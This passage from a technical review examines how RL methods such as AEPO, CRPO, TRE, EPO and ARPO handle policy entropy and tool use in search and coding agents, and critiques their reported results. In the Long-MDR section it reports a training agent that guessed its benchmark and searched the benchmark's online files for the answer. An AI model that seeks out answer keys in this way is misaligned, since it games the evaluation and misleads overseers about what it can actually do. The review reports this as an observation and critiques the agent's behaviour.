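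When Cao and colleagues reran AEPO, its accuracy declined late in training and its gradient norm fluctuated sharply. They attribute this to noisy trajectories and an entropy factor that applies to all tokens. They started from a base model, while the AEPO paper's tests on these reasoning tasks used instruction-tuned models, and this difference may have contributed. Xue and colleagues had already found that base models are prone to collapse when they train on several turns of Python output.

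AEPO still outperformed plain tool training by 7.4 points and kept calling tools, while the plain agent averaged only about one call for every two attempts. Cao and colleagues interpret AEPO's frequent calls as a sign of uncontrolled exploration. The calls may have been repetitive, but their number alone isn't enough to tell. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark outside the training data, AEPO solved 43.4% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, close to SimpleTIR's 43.9% and TAO-RL's 45.3%.

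### Learning from a better-informed copy

High entropy can also help decide when an agent should learn from a teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, one model acts as both student and teacher. The teacher sees extra information, such as a successful trajectory for the same question. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, which gives it much more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end.

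Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation*, compared the student and teacher on a web-search task from GAIA. After each tool call, the student's entropy rose sharply, as in the ARPO pilot, while the entropy of the teacher, which had seen a few demonstrations, dropped significantly. They suggest that the teacher becomes confident by following the demonstrated route. In the perfume example, a teacher that has seen a solution naming Britney Spears would have little doubt after two conflicting passages. A student that copies this confidence might learn to skip the search that would resolve the conflict.

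Their method, CRPO, calculates the student's entropy minus the teacher's at each position and ranks the positions across all attempts at a question. It pulls the student towards the teacher at the 30% with the lowest values, where the teacher tends to be relatively uncertain, and pushes it away at the other 70%. (The printed entropy formulas lack a minus sign, which would reverse the ranking, but the explanation makes the intended direction clear.) The loss is

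−log( Σ e^(−D/τ) over the selected 30% / Σ e^(−D/τ) over all positions )

where τ is 1 and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's.

Suppose one selected position has a divergence of 0.1, and two others have divergences of 0.1 and 2.0. The loss pulls the student towards the teacher at the first position with a weight of 0.53. It pushes the student away from the teacher at the other two, with a weight of 0.47 at the second but only 0.07 at the third, where the student and teacher disagree most. The gradient of the divergence is often larger when the distributions differ more, which may partly offset the smaller weight. Even so, the weights favour positions where the student and teacher already agree, although the method is meant to resist a teacher that is much more confident than the student.

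CRPO can train with this loss alone or combine it with GRPO. On the same ten datasets as AEPO, the average scores were:

| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| ARPO | 55.3 | 58.3 |
| Self-distillation at every position | 28.2 | 34.3 |
| CRPO | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| CRPO with GRPO | 58.5 | 60.7 |

The large gap between CRPO and ordinary self-distillation is good evidence that copying the teacher everywhere harms these agents. The comparison with other reinforcement learning methods is less certain. The GRPO and ARPO scores match those in the AEPO paper on every dataset, so Wu, Liu and colleagues probably took them from earlier work instead of rerunning the methods. They also do not compare CRPO with AEPO, whose published scores of 56.3 and 60.1 are close to CRPO's.

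They also varied the share of selected positions and found that performance peaked at 30%. They report a substantial drop at 100%, where they say the method becomes ordinary self-distillation. But under the printed loss, selecting every position makes the two sums equal, so the loss is always zero and has no gradient. The combined method would then become GRPO without a reference-model penalty. The reported result at 100% must therefore come from a different loss.

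When training Qwen3-8B, CRPO's entropy stayed close to ARPO's and well below GRPO's, but it was more accurate than both. This suggests that an agent can perform well without especially high entropy. Under ordinary self-distillation, entropy collapsed between steps 60 and 100, yet the agent made far more tool calls than under CRPO, so an agent can keep calling tools often after its entropy collapses.

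## Keeping policy entropy within a range during training

The methods in the previous section change how strongly training updates particular tokens, and policy entropy shifts as a side effect. A trainer can also act on policy entropy directly. The oldest way is an entropy bonus, which adds average token entropy H to the objective:

objective = reward term + α H

The weight α sets how much the bonus counts. Entropy bonuses are standard in reinforcement learning for games and robotics, where they keep an agent from settling on one action too early, but they have mostly helped language models little.

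### Why a plain entropy bonus can fail

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, attribute the problem with the entropy bonus to the size of the vocabulary. An Atari game offers about ten actions, and a random one usually leaves the player in a valid position, but a language model chooses from about 150,000 tokens, few of which make sense at any given point. The bonus rewards spreading probability over tokens whether or not they make sense.

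Rewarding entropy even favours nonsensical tokens, because there are so many of them. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one next token. Moving 1% of it to a single plausible alternative raises entropy by 0.056 nats. Spreading that 1% evenly over the whole vocabulary raises entropy by 0.175 nats, about three times as much, although each token receives less than one ten-millionth of the total probability.

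The errors then accumulate over a long output. If the model draws a ruinous token with probability ε at each position, the chance of writing T tokens without one is

(1 − ε)^T

With ε at 0.001, this is 60% for 512 tokens and 0.03% for 8,192. The formula is too pessimistic for a model that can notice and correct a mistake. But an agent may be less able to recover from a mistake inside a tool call, where one stray token can make the call unreadable.

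Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO at different maximum output lengths. They used the MATH competition problems and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With short limits (512 tokens on MATH and 32 on Countdown), bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. On MATH, every weight they tried reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30.0 points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, where accuracy fell to about zero.

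These results fit the explanation, but they don't measure how much probability leaked into the tail. A longer limit also lets the model continue reasoning that a short limit would cut off. The experiments involved no tools.

### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Trust Region Entropy (TRE), the method that Huang and colleagues propose, computes the bonus over a small set of likely tokens. One version uses the two likeliest tokens. The other uses the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. The software rescales the probabilities in the set to sum to 1, computes their entropy, and multiplies it by

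log(vocabulary size) / log(set size)

so that the largest possible bonus is the same as for the full vocabulary.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.95 to searching, 0.03 to opening a Python call, 0.015 to answering, and 0.005 to everything else. The 99% set contains the three sensible options, so the bonus encourages only those. If the probability of searching rises to 0.995, the set contains only searching and the bonus is zero. The 99% version therefore can't bring back an option the agent has almost stopped choosing. The two-token version still can, but it also raises the probability of the second most likely token where only one token is correct.

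The table shows the percentage of correct attempts, with eight attempts at each of 5,000 test problems. The third row uses the rule from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, and KL-Cov is one of Cui and colleagues' covariance methods.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Plain bonus, weight 0.001 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
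| Updates on the most uncertain 20% of tokens | 57.2 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| TRE, two tokens | 58.3 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| TRE, 99% set | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

TRE improves modestly on PPO in every column, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. On the smaller model, KL-Cov does nearly as well.

The weights are further evidence that the tail causes the damage. For a set of two tokens, the scaling factor is about 17, so TRE's weight of 0.001 acts like 0.017 per nat. That is higher than the plain weight of 0.01 that reduced Countdown accuracy to about zero, yet TRE improved accuracy. Widening the set by raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% also lowered the smaller model's Countdown accuracy from 67.0 to 65.7.

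Huang and colleagues also tracked the average probability of the most likely token. Under PPO on Countdown, it rose to about 0.99. With the two-token version of TRE, it dropped to about 0.67 partway through training, while with the 99% version it settled near 0.9. The two versions reached similar final accuracy, so the large drop in confidence did little lasting harm in this case.

### Adjusting the bonus to a target

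A fixed weight is also a problem because the right value changes with the data and the stage of training. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found the entropy bonus so sensitive to both the weight and the training data that they set a target entropy instead of choosing the weight in advance. The software then adjusts the weight according to the gap between the target and the current entropy. This keeps entropy from falling below the target but does nothing to lower it when it is above the target.

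The models solve mathematics and coding problems in a single turn, without tools. Training raised average accuracy across two AIME tests and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 57.8% to 72.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 43.6% to 57.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training also used filtered data and gradually longer outputs, so the gains can't be attributed to entropy control alone.

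He and colleagues also noticed that an entropy bonus still applies to uninformative groups, whose advantages are all zero. As such groups become more common, a growing part of the update only makes the model more random. He and colleagues therefore drop these groups from the batch. Agent trainers who add a bonus face the same problem whenever a task set contains many questions that are too easy or too hard.

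They also found that larger batches and groups had little effect on the fall in entropy. Splitting each batch into more mini-batches, or reusing data, made entropy fall faster and generally hurt test accuracy. An adaptive bonus or a higher clipping limit slowed the fall, but entropy still dropped faster than when each batch was used for only one update. ARPO and AEPO make eight updates per batch, which may cause part of the entropy loss that AEPO's clipping rule is meant to limit.

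### Tying entropy to its past average

In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that policy entropy needs both an upper and a lower limit when agents train on long tasks. In their experiments with ordinary PPO, entropy fluctuated severely rather than simply falling, while rewards stagnated. They call this the exploration-exploitation cascade failure. They explain that the same parameters produce every turn, so a change that encourages exploration early in a task also makes later turns more random. Because the reward arrives only at the end, nothing corrects the disturbance along the way.

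They tested this by giving the entropy bonus more weight in early turns than in late ones. In the introduction, they report that the entropy curves for early and late steps stayed nearly identical to those under a uniform bonus, which would support the claim. But later in the paper, they report that the same schedule made late-step entropy drop too quickly. If so, training can influence late turns separately.

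Another, more basic problem with the claim is that shared parameters don't force entropy to be the same in every turn, because the model's probabilities depend on the text so far. In the ARPO pilot, entropy differed widely between positions in the same trajectory. Li, Im and Li attributed similar swings to interference between failed and successful trajectories.

EPO, short for Entropy-regularized Policy Optimization, adds two terms to the reward objective:

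λ ( H − β α P )

H is the average token entropy, and λ is the weight of the bonus. P is a penalty on tokens outside a permitted range. For a token with entropy h, it is

max(0, κ_l H̄ − h) + max(0, h − κ_r H̄)

where H̄ is the average of policy entropy over all earlier training steps. With limits κ_l and κ_r of 0.5 and 1.5, and a past average of 0.8 nats, tokens between 0.4 and 1.2 nats incur no penalty. The factor β changes the strength of the penalty over a run of K steps:

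β = 1 + exp( −3k / (K/2) )

It starts at 2, falls to 1.05 by the middle and ends near 1.

In the appendix, Xu and colleagues recommend limits of 0.5 and 1.5 times the past average entropy, but their experiments used 0 and 2. Entropy is never negative, so the lower limit of 0 had no effect. The penalty therefore applied only to tokens with more than twice the past average entropy, and only the plain entropy bonus opposed a collapse.

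Even the upper limit is weak as written, because the objective still rewards higher entropy above it, just 10 to 20% less strongly. Above the limit, an extra nat of entropy adds λ(1 − αβ) to the objective. Xu and colleagues give α as 0.1, so this is between 0.8λ and 0.9λ.

An effective lower limit on each token's entropy could cause problems because it would raise the entropy of word endings, brackets and tool-call syntax, where the model should be certain. A lower limit on average entropy would avoid this.

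### EPO's results

Xu and colleagues tested EPO in ALFWorld, the household tasks described earlier, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of a school science laboratory with tasks such as testing whether a material conducts electricity. Tasks can take more than 30 turns, and the agent earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for ScienceWorld and the 3-billion-parameter version for ALFWorld, and they trained each method with three random seeds. The table gives average success rates after training levelled off:

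| Environment and algorithm | Seen variants, without EPO | Seen variants, with EPO | Unseen variants, without EPO | Unseen variants, with EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4 | 96.8 | 39.1 | 96.2 |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3 | 73.4 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3 | 75.8 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

The headline improvement of 152% comes from the first row, where the PPO baseline did badly. On the same tasks, GRPO reached 81.6% without EPO, and adding EPO raised that by 2.2 points. The gain with GRPO on ALFWorld is more informative because the baseline was already learning. EPO's effect on peak scores is less consistent. With PPO on ALFWorld, the average of each seed's best score on seen variants fell from 95.8 to 85.4 when EPO was added.

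The ScienceWorld averages also depend on the window Xu and colleagues chose for each seed, based on when they judged that the run had levelled off. For PPO alone, the windows covered the last 15 to 20 of 120 steps, and with EPO they covered the last 50 to 60. For one seed of GRPO with EPO, the window ran from step 60 to step 80 and left out the last 40 steps. A fixed window, such as the one they used for ALFWorld, would have kept any unstable final stretch in the average.

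The EPO ablations suggest that the penalty matters much more in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, PPO with the bonus but no penalty levelled off at 50 to 60% success, compared with 80 to 100% for full EPO. In ALFWorld, the penalty mainly made training faster. Holding β constant slowed early progress there but hardly changed the final result.

The large effect in ScienceWorld is hard to explain from the printed objective, in which the penalty only slightly weakens the bonus on some tokens. Perhaps the code doesn't multiply the penalty by λ. In that case, with λ at 0.001 and α at 0.1, the penalty would be at least 100 times as strong as the bonus, and EPO would work mainly by preventing entropy from getting too high.

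Xu and colleagues also argue theoretically that, without the penalty, the total deviation of entropy from its reference level can grow with the square of the number of turns. But the size of the vocabulary limits a token's entropy, so the deviation in each turn is bounded and the total can grow no faster than in proportion to the number of turns, with or without EPO. The proof for EPO also assumes that entropy stays inside the permitted range, which is what the method is supposed to achieve.

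### How far these tasks resemble search and coding

In ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, as in search and coding tasks, the agent acts over many turns, reads responses it didn't write, and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. An agent stuck in a loop wastes turns, much as one that repeats a search does.

Simulators, search engines and interpreters return different kinds of text. A simulator describes a room or reports that an action failed, usually in familiar sentences. A search engine returns passages by many writers, which may contradict one another, and an interpreter can return anything from one number to a long error trace. The ARPO pilot found that entropy rose by different amounts after search results and interpreter output, so an entropy range that suits a simulator may not suit either of these tools.

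ALFWorld also offers a limited set of commands, while a search query or a program can be almost any text. High entropy in a household command usually reflects a choice between objects or places, but in a query it may only reflect a choice between synonyms. EPO's results are good evidence that unstable entropy can accompany failed training on long tasks, but they don't show that its penalty would keep a search agent's queries or a coding agent's programs varied.

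### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with real search tools and much longer trajectories. Their agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, answers questions about images. It can search for text or images, run a reverse image search, open web pages and crop pictures. During training, they raised the limit on tool turns from 25 to 50 and then 75, with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

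Small changes in confidence have large effects over so many turns. If an agent chooses its most likely option 90% of the time at each of 75 decisions, it chooses that option at every decision in only 0.04% of its attempts. If it chooses that option 99% of the time, the share rises to 47%. With two options per decision, this change lowers the entropy of each decision by only 0.27 nats.

Tai and colleagues don't apply strong entropy pressure from the start, because early training already explores a lot and a bonus could interfere with learning from new successes. They wait for signs of collapse. The software keeps moving averages of entropy, H̄, and of the answer score, ā, and compares them with their values w updates earlier. It declares a collapse when

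H̄(before) − H̄(now) ≥ δ_H and |ā(now) − ā(before)| ≤ δ_a

for several checks in a row. Entropy must have fallen sharply while the score stayed flat. The score here leaves out bonuses and penalties for behaviour, which could hide a plateau. Tai and colleagues don't give the values of w, δ_H or δ_a.

After a collapse, training restores the model and optimizer from the last pre-collapse checkpoint. It then continues with an entropy bonus of 0.005 and a learning rate reduced from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

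In the main run, Tai and colleagues went back to step 20 and trained for five more steps. When training had first continued past that step, entropy had dropped and validation performance had stopped improving. After the restart, entropy eventually recovered, the policy drifted more slowly from the reference model, and validation performance was higher. The resumed agent reached 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of difficult questions that combine images with web research.

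The size of the improvement is uncertain. Tai and colleagues show the original run's scores only in a chart, and they give a limit of 75 tool turns for the resumed agent's score but no limit for the original's. The limit greatly affects the score, and with 50 turns they report 35.7% for Long-MDR on the same benchmark. If the earlier scores used a shorter limit, some of the apparent recovery came from allowing more turns.

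The rescue also changes several things at once. A lower learning rate would slow drift from the reference model even without the bonus, and resampling from step 20 could produce a better run by chance. Separating these effects would take three more continuations from the same checkpoint, one with the original settings, one with only the lower learning rate and one with only the bonus. These would be short by the project's standards, since generating trajectories took about 25 minutes per step, or roughly two hours for each five-step continuation.

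Higher entropy didn't necessarily mean more useful research. Average tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five, but the turn limit tripled over the same period. Failed trajectories used more calls than successful ones at every step.

One training trajectory from step 16 shows how repetitive a long search can be. The agent had to count the red life rings beside a hotel pool in a photograph, and it used all 75 calls. Many of its queries rearranged the same few words, such as "infinity pool", "sunset" and "red life rings". It used five different tools, so a count of tools would make the search look varied. The agent also guessed that the question came from BrowseComp-V³ and looked for the answer in the benchmark's online files. Tai and colleagues blocked such pages during formal evaluation. The agent's final answer was correct, so training would reinforce the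 whole trajectory if the rest of the group did worse.

### Five versions of one search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes repeated attempts to stabilise a text-based search agent. This is the guide cited earlier by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, and the agent is the one whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070. It has 4 billion parameters, and training changed only a small set of added weights. Verma went through five versions:

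| Version | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Collapsed |
| 2 and 3 | Rose out of control |
| 4, with a higher upper clipping limit | Still not stable enough |
| 5, with Clip-Cov | Oscillated, with swings that shrank over time |

The sequence shows how easily a remedy for entropy collapse can raise entropy too far. Clip-Cov, the other covariance method from Cui and colleagues, may have worked better here because it restrains the updates that reduce entropy most instead of rewarding randomness everywhere. But in the earlier comparison in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a Clip-Cov model failed after thousands of steps. Verma reports a peak at step 750, so the run may have been too short for the same problem to appear.

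The fifth version was also the most accurate, although its exact accuracy is unclear. On validation sets of about 36 questions each, it answered 66.7% of TriviaQA questions and 41.7% of Natural Questions correctly. With 500 questions per dataset, those scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%. It ranked first in two evaluations of that larger size, but its overall average was 30.8% in one and 23.1% in the other. Both should have tested the same model, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

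### When falling entropy is healthy

Xu and colleagues plot a stable EPO run in which entropy fell from 1.2 to 0.3 nats while rewards kept rising. Anyone who treated every large fall in entropy as a collapse would have interrupted a successful run. The agent may have been learning to reject bad actions, and it still succeeded on new variants of its tasks.

The rule that Tai and colleagues use is better because it also requires the score to stall. But a stalled score can have several causes, and the rewards within each group of attempts help to distinguish them:

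| While entropy falls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The score rises and more tool calls are valid | Healthy learning |
| The score is flat and most groups contain only successes | The agent has mastered these questions and needs harder ones |
| The score is flat and most groups contain only failures that look alike | Lost exploration |
| The score is flat but many groups still contain both outcomes | The attempts still carry a signal, so the update may be at fault |

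An entropy bonus makes sense mainly in the third case. In the second, it would make a successful agent less reliable without teaching it anything. Verma similarly recommends checking the spread of rewards and response length alongside entropy.

Comparing the current model with an earlier checkpoint can test more directly whether exploration has been lost. Suppose the earlier checkpoint solved a question in 5% of its attempts and the current model fails it 64 times in a row. A model with a 5% success rate would do that less than 4% of the time, so the current model has probably become less likely to find the solution. If the earlier checkpoint also fails every time, its higher entropy wasn't producing useful exploration on that question, and returning to it would be unlikely to help.

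## Evidence on whether tool use stays varied

The published results for ARPO and AEPO are mostly accuracy scores and counts of tool calls. An agent could do well on both while sending much the same queries in every attempt, so neither is direct evidence that its tool use stays varied. The results are still an indirect test, because if branching helps an agent learn useful calls it would otherwise miss, its accuracy should improve, and other groups should see the same improvement when they repeat the training.

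### Accuracy of GRPO, ARPO and AEPO

Dong and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on models that they had already fine-tuned to use tools. In one, Qwen2.5 and Llama models trained on 10,000 tasks and took ten tests, five in mathematics and five that need outside knowledge. In the other, Qwen3 models trained on only 1,000 hard search questions and took tests of web research, including GAIA. The scores come from the papers on ARPO and AEPO:

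| Model and test | GRPO | ARPO | AEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, average of ten tests | 50.4 | 52.8 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of ten tests | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, average of ten tests | 51.1 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 32.0 | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GAIA | 36.9 | 43.7 | 47.6 |

ARPO beats GRPO in every row, and AEPO beats ARPO wherever both have a score. Some of this gain may be achievable without using entropy. The AEPO paper also includes GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), which finds states that several trajectories happen to share and compares the agent's next actions. GiGPO averaged 53.2 on Llama and 57.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. Its lead over GRPO was half as large as ARPO's on Llama and a third as large on Qwen.

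### How few questions separate the methods

The full GAIA benchmark has 466 questions, but the scores for its three difficulty levels are consistent with a subset of 103. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO answered 33 of these correctly, ARPO 40 and AEPO 47. With Qwen3-14B, the counts were 38, 45 and 49. ARPO answered seven more questions than GRPO with both models.

Whether chance could easily explain ARPO's seven-question lead over GRPO depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If ARPO answered seven questions that GRPO missed and lost none, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1.6% of the time. If it gained 14 and lost seven, the figure would be about 19%. The papers report only totals, so these counts are unknown.

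The ten-test averages are sensitive to a few AIME problems. One problem changes the score on either AIME test by 3.3 points and the average by 0.33. On Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO solved three more AIME problems than GRPO, which accounts for a little over half of its lead. The result on Llama is more convincing because ARPO scored higher on all ten tests and AIME accounts for only about a third of the difference.

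The AEPO paper also reports a consistent ranking across both Qwen3 models and five web-research benchmarks, with AEPO first, ARPO second and GRPO third in all ten cases. Chance differences in the questions are unlikely to explain this ranking, but chance differences in training could, because each trained model is tested on all five benchmarks. Neither paper's description of its experiments mentions repeating the training with different random seeds, so the ten cases may rest on a single run of each method per model.

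Results on WebWalkerQA, which requires following links through websites, illustrate how much scores can change for other reasons. GRPO with Qwen3-14B scores 30.0 in the July 2025 ARPO paper and 38.5 in the October 2025 AEPO paper, a gain of 17 questions on the 200-question subset. ARPO rises from 36.0 to 40.5, so its lead over GRPO shrinks from 12 questions to four. The change in GRPO's score is larger than ARPO's lead over GRPO on any benchmark with Qwen3-14B.

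The AEPO paper does not explain the change. Both papers report the same scores for GRPO and ARPO on GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and XBench, another test of web research, so Dong and colleagues may have rerun only the WebWalkerQA evaluation. AEPO's score on WebWalkerQA is 43.0 in the abstract but 44.5 in the results table. The scores by difficulty level add up to 44.5.

The quality of the tools matters about as much as the training method. In these experiments, a second language model, the browser, reads web pages and summarises them for the agent. When Dong and colleagues removed the browser from the Qwen3-8B agent trained with ARPO, it answered 34 GAIA questions instead of 40, one more than the GRPO agent with a browser. When they gave the 14-billion-parameter agent a larger browser model, it answered 49 instead of 45, matching AEPO's score with the ordinary browser.

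### Reruns by other groups

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, compared these methods while studying agents that overuse tools. They fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, far fewer than the roughly 55,000 behind ARPO, and then used AEPO's reinforcement learning data. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5 models, with the average number of tool calls per question at test time in brackets:

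| Model and tasks | GRPO | ARPO | AEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mathematics | 51.7 (1.13) | 55.1 (1.12) | Not reported |
| 3B, knowledge | 36.3 (2.54) | 38.5 (2.35) | Not reported |
| 7B, mathematics | 60.2 (0.96) | 62.8 (1.05) | 62.2 (1.10) |
| 7B, knowledge | 46.8 (2.87) | 41.2 (2.05) | 44.3 (4.52) |

ARPO beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons. The exception was knowledge questions with the larger model, where ARPO scored 5.6 points below GRPO. In the original ARPO experiments, it led by slightly under one point on the same four datasets. In mathematics, three or four AIME problems account for more than three-quarters of ARPO's gain over GRPO.

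The rerun doesn't necessarily contradict the original result. All its knowledge scores were lower, with GRPO at 46.8 compared with 58.5 in the ARPO paper. Less fine-tuning could have left the agents worse at searching, and branching may help less when most continuations fail.

In the rerun described earlier, Li, Wang and colleagues found that ARPO scored about a point higher than GRPO on Llama and about a point lower on Qwen2.5-7B. Across the two groups, ARPO beat GRPO in four of six comparisons, and AEPO beat it in one of three. The methods often help, but less reliably than the original papers suggest.

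Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BranPO*, provide another comparison. They trained several methods on the data from Search-R1 and tested them on the same four question-answering datasets:

| Method | How it chooses where to branch | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ARPO | Entropy after tool responses | 47.2 |
| Tree-GRPO | At random | 48.1 |
| AEPO | Entropy, with a penalty for consecutive branches | 48.7 |
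| BranPO | Late steps whose continuations change the outcome | 53.2 |

Random branching scored between the two entropy-guided methods. These methods also assign credit differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, but it shows no sign of a large advantage from entropy guidance on these tasks.

BranPO (Branching Relative Policy Optimization) selects branches by their outcomes. It cuts a finished trajectory near the end and samples a new continuation, seeking one with the opposite outcome, success or failure, from the original. On hard questions, it moves the cut back one step at a time until it finds one or exhausts its budget. Every branch it keeps therefore differs in outcome from the original, whereas the continuations from a high-entropy step may all succeed or all fail.

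An ablation in *Branching Policy Optimization* gives more support to using entropy to choose branch points. On WebShop, a simulated shop, branching at the highest-entropy steps scored 67.8 (±1.3). Branching at the lowest-entropy steps scored 60.8 (±1.7), worse than GRPO, because the continuations were nearly identical. The highest-entropy rule also did better than random or evenly spaced branch points, and came within 0.6 points of a rule that used a separate network to predict where continuations would differ in value.

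This is good evidence that entropy can help an agent choose where to branch. It doesn't show whether ARPO's version works, because ARPO measures entropy only on the tokens after a tool response and, in its released code, appears to use the entropy from an earlier turn.

### Success over several attempts

Pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, depends on variety in a way that ordinary accuracy doesn't. If one agent always solves the same half of its tasks and another has a 50% chance on every task, both have an accuracy of 50%. With five independent attempts at each task, the first still solves 50% and the second solves about 97%.

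Dong and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B solved 61.2% of GAIA questions in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) when trained with ARPO, and 65.0% when trained with AEPO. They credit such gains to more efficient exploration of tool use.

Converting the scores to questions gives a different picture:

| GAIA questions solved, out of 103 | ARPO | AEPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one attempt | 45 | 49 | 4 |
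| With five attempts | 63 | 67 | 4 |
| Added by the extra attempts | 18 | 18 | 0 |

AEPO was more accurate than ARPO, but extra attempts helped both agents about equally. Going from one attempt to five on Humanity's Last Exam added 14.0 points for ARPO and 14.8 for AEPO, which gives little sign that AEPO's attempts were more varied. ARPO's score on XBench rose from 32% with one attempt to 59% with five, but Dong and colleagues also switched to Chinese prompts for the pass@5 test, which improved performance on that all-Chinese benchmark.

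The pass@5 comparisons do not include GRPO, so they can't show that entropy-guided branching preserved variety that ordinary training would have lost. The most useful baselines would be a GRPO agent and the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuned model was less accurate on a single attempt but solved more questions over many attempts, the agent would have become more reliable during reinforcement learning but lost some solutions it could once find.

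A high pass@5 also doesn't require varied tool calls. Zhao and colleagues took two search agents that had been fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and let each complete a trajectory. They then cut the trajectory just before the final answer and sampled 32 continuations, all with the same earlier queries and search results. The share of questions with at least one correct continuation was 10 to 25% higher than the share that a single continuation got right.

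The agents could search again after the cut, so some of this gain may have come from new calls. But an agent could also reach a better conclusion by rereading the same passages. In the perfume question, five attempts might send identical searches and differ only in whether they answer "McComb" or "McComb, Mississippi". Under exact-match scoring, pass@5 would count the question as solved even though all five attempts used the tool in the same way.

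### The claim of half the tool calls

Dong and colleagues found that ARPO made half as many tool calls as GRPO, but that comparison used only Qwen2.5-7B. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they still claim more broadly that ARPO needs half the tool-use budget of existing methods.

As the section on branching explained, shared calls probably don't account for the whole reduction. To see how much shorter the trajectories must also have become, suppose both methods produce 16 of them, and ARPO starts eight from the question and eight more after a first tool response. If each complete ARPO trajectory contains c calls on average, the total number of new calls is

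8c + 8(c − 1) = 16c − 8

GRPO makes 16g calls, where g is its average per trajectory. To reach half of that, ARPO needs

c = g/2 + 1/2

| Calls per GRPO trajectory | Calls per ARPO trajectory if the total halves | Reduction per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 38% |

Under these assumptions, more of the saving has to come from the agent making fewer calls as the search gets longer. The paper's description of the comparison doesn't specify whether a call shared by several branches counts once or once for each branch. If it counts once for each branch, shorter trajectories must explain the whole saving.

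The test-time counts from Chen and colleagues are easier to interpret, because agents don't branch during a test. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ARPO made 29% fewer calls than GRPO on knowledge questions but was less accurate. With the smaller model, it made 7% fewer calls and was more accurate. In mathematics, the two methods made about the same number of calls.

In tests on Wikipedia-style knowledge questions, AEPO made 4.52 tool calls per question, more than twice as many as ARPO. Dong and colleagues report that AEPO consistently used fewer calls than ARPO, but their figure comes from training on web research, so both results may be accurate. Cao and colleagues also found that AEPO called tools often in mathematics, so it doesn't seem to reduce tool use in general.

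### Efficiency or avoidance

A fall in the number of calls can mean that an agent has stopped making useless calls, or that it has stopped making useful ones. Suppose an agent can answer half its questions from memory and needs two searches for the rest. Before training, it makes two searches for every question. Afterward, it averages one. These three agents have the same average:

| | Searches when memory is enough | Searches when it needs to search | Average |
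|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Less persistent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids searching when it matters | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first agent has learned when to use the tool. Accuracy helps distinguish the agents, but better reasoning or answer formatting could keep accuracy up even if search gets worse.

Results from Chen and colleagues confirm that the number of calls is a limited measure of tool use. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 2.54 calls on knowledge questions and an F1 score of 11.2. After GRPO, it averaged 2.87 calls and scored 46.8. Calls rose by 13% while the score quadrupled, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than more calls.

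Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO) measures whether an agent needs its tools. In each group of 16 training attempts, the agent must make at least two without tools. The prompt forbids tool calls, and the software blocks any that the model still tries to make. If these attempts succeed, the question probably didn't require a tool.

EAPO then multiplies the reward of an attempt that made c calls by

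d + (1 − d) e^(−β(c − c_min))

where d is the share of attempts that failed, c_min is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5 for illustration, consider a correct attempt that made two calls more than the minimum. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeeded, it keeps 53% of its reward. If only four succeeded, it keeps 84%. The agent therefore has more reason to drop extra calls on easy questions than on hard ones.

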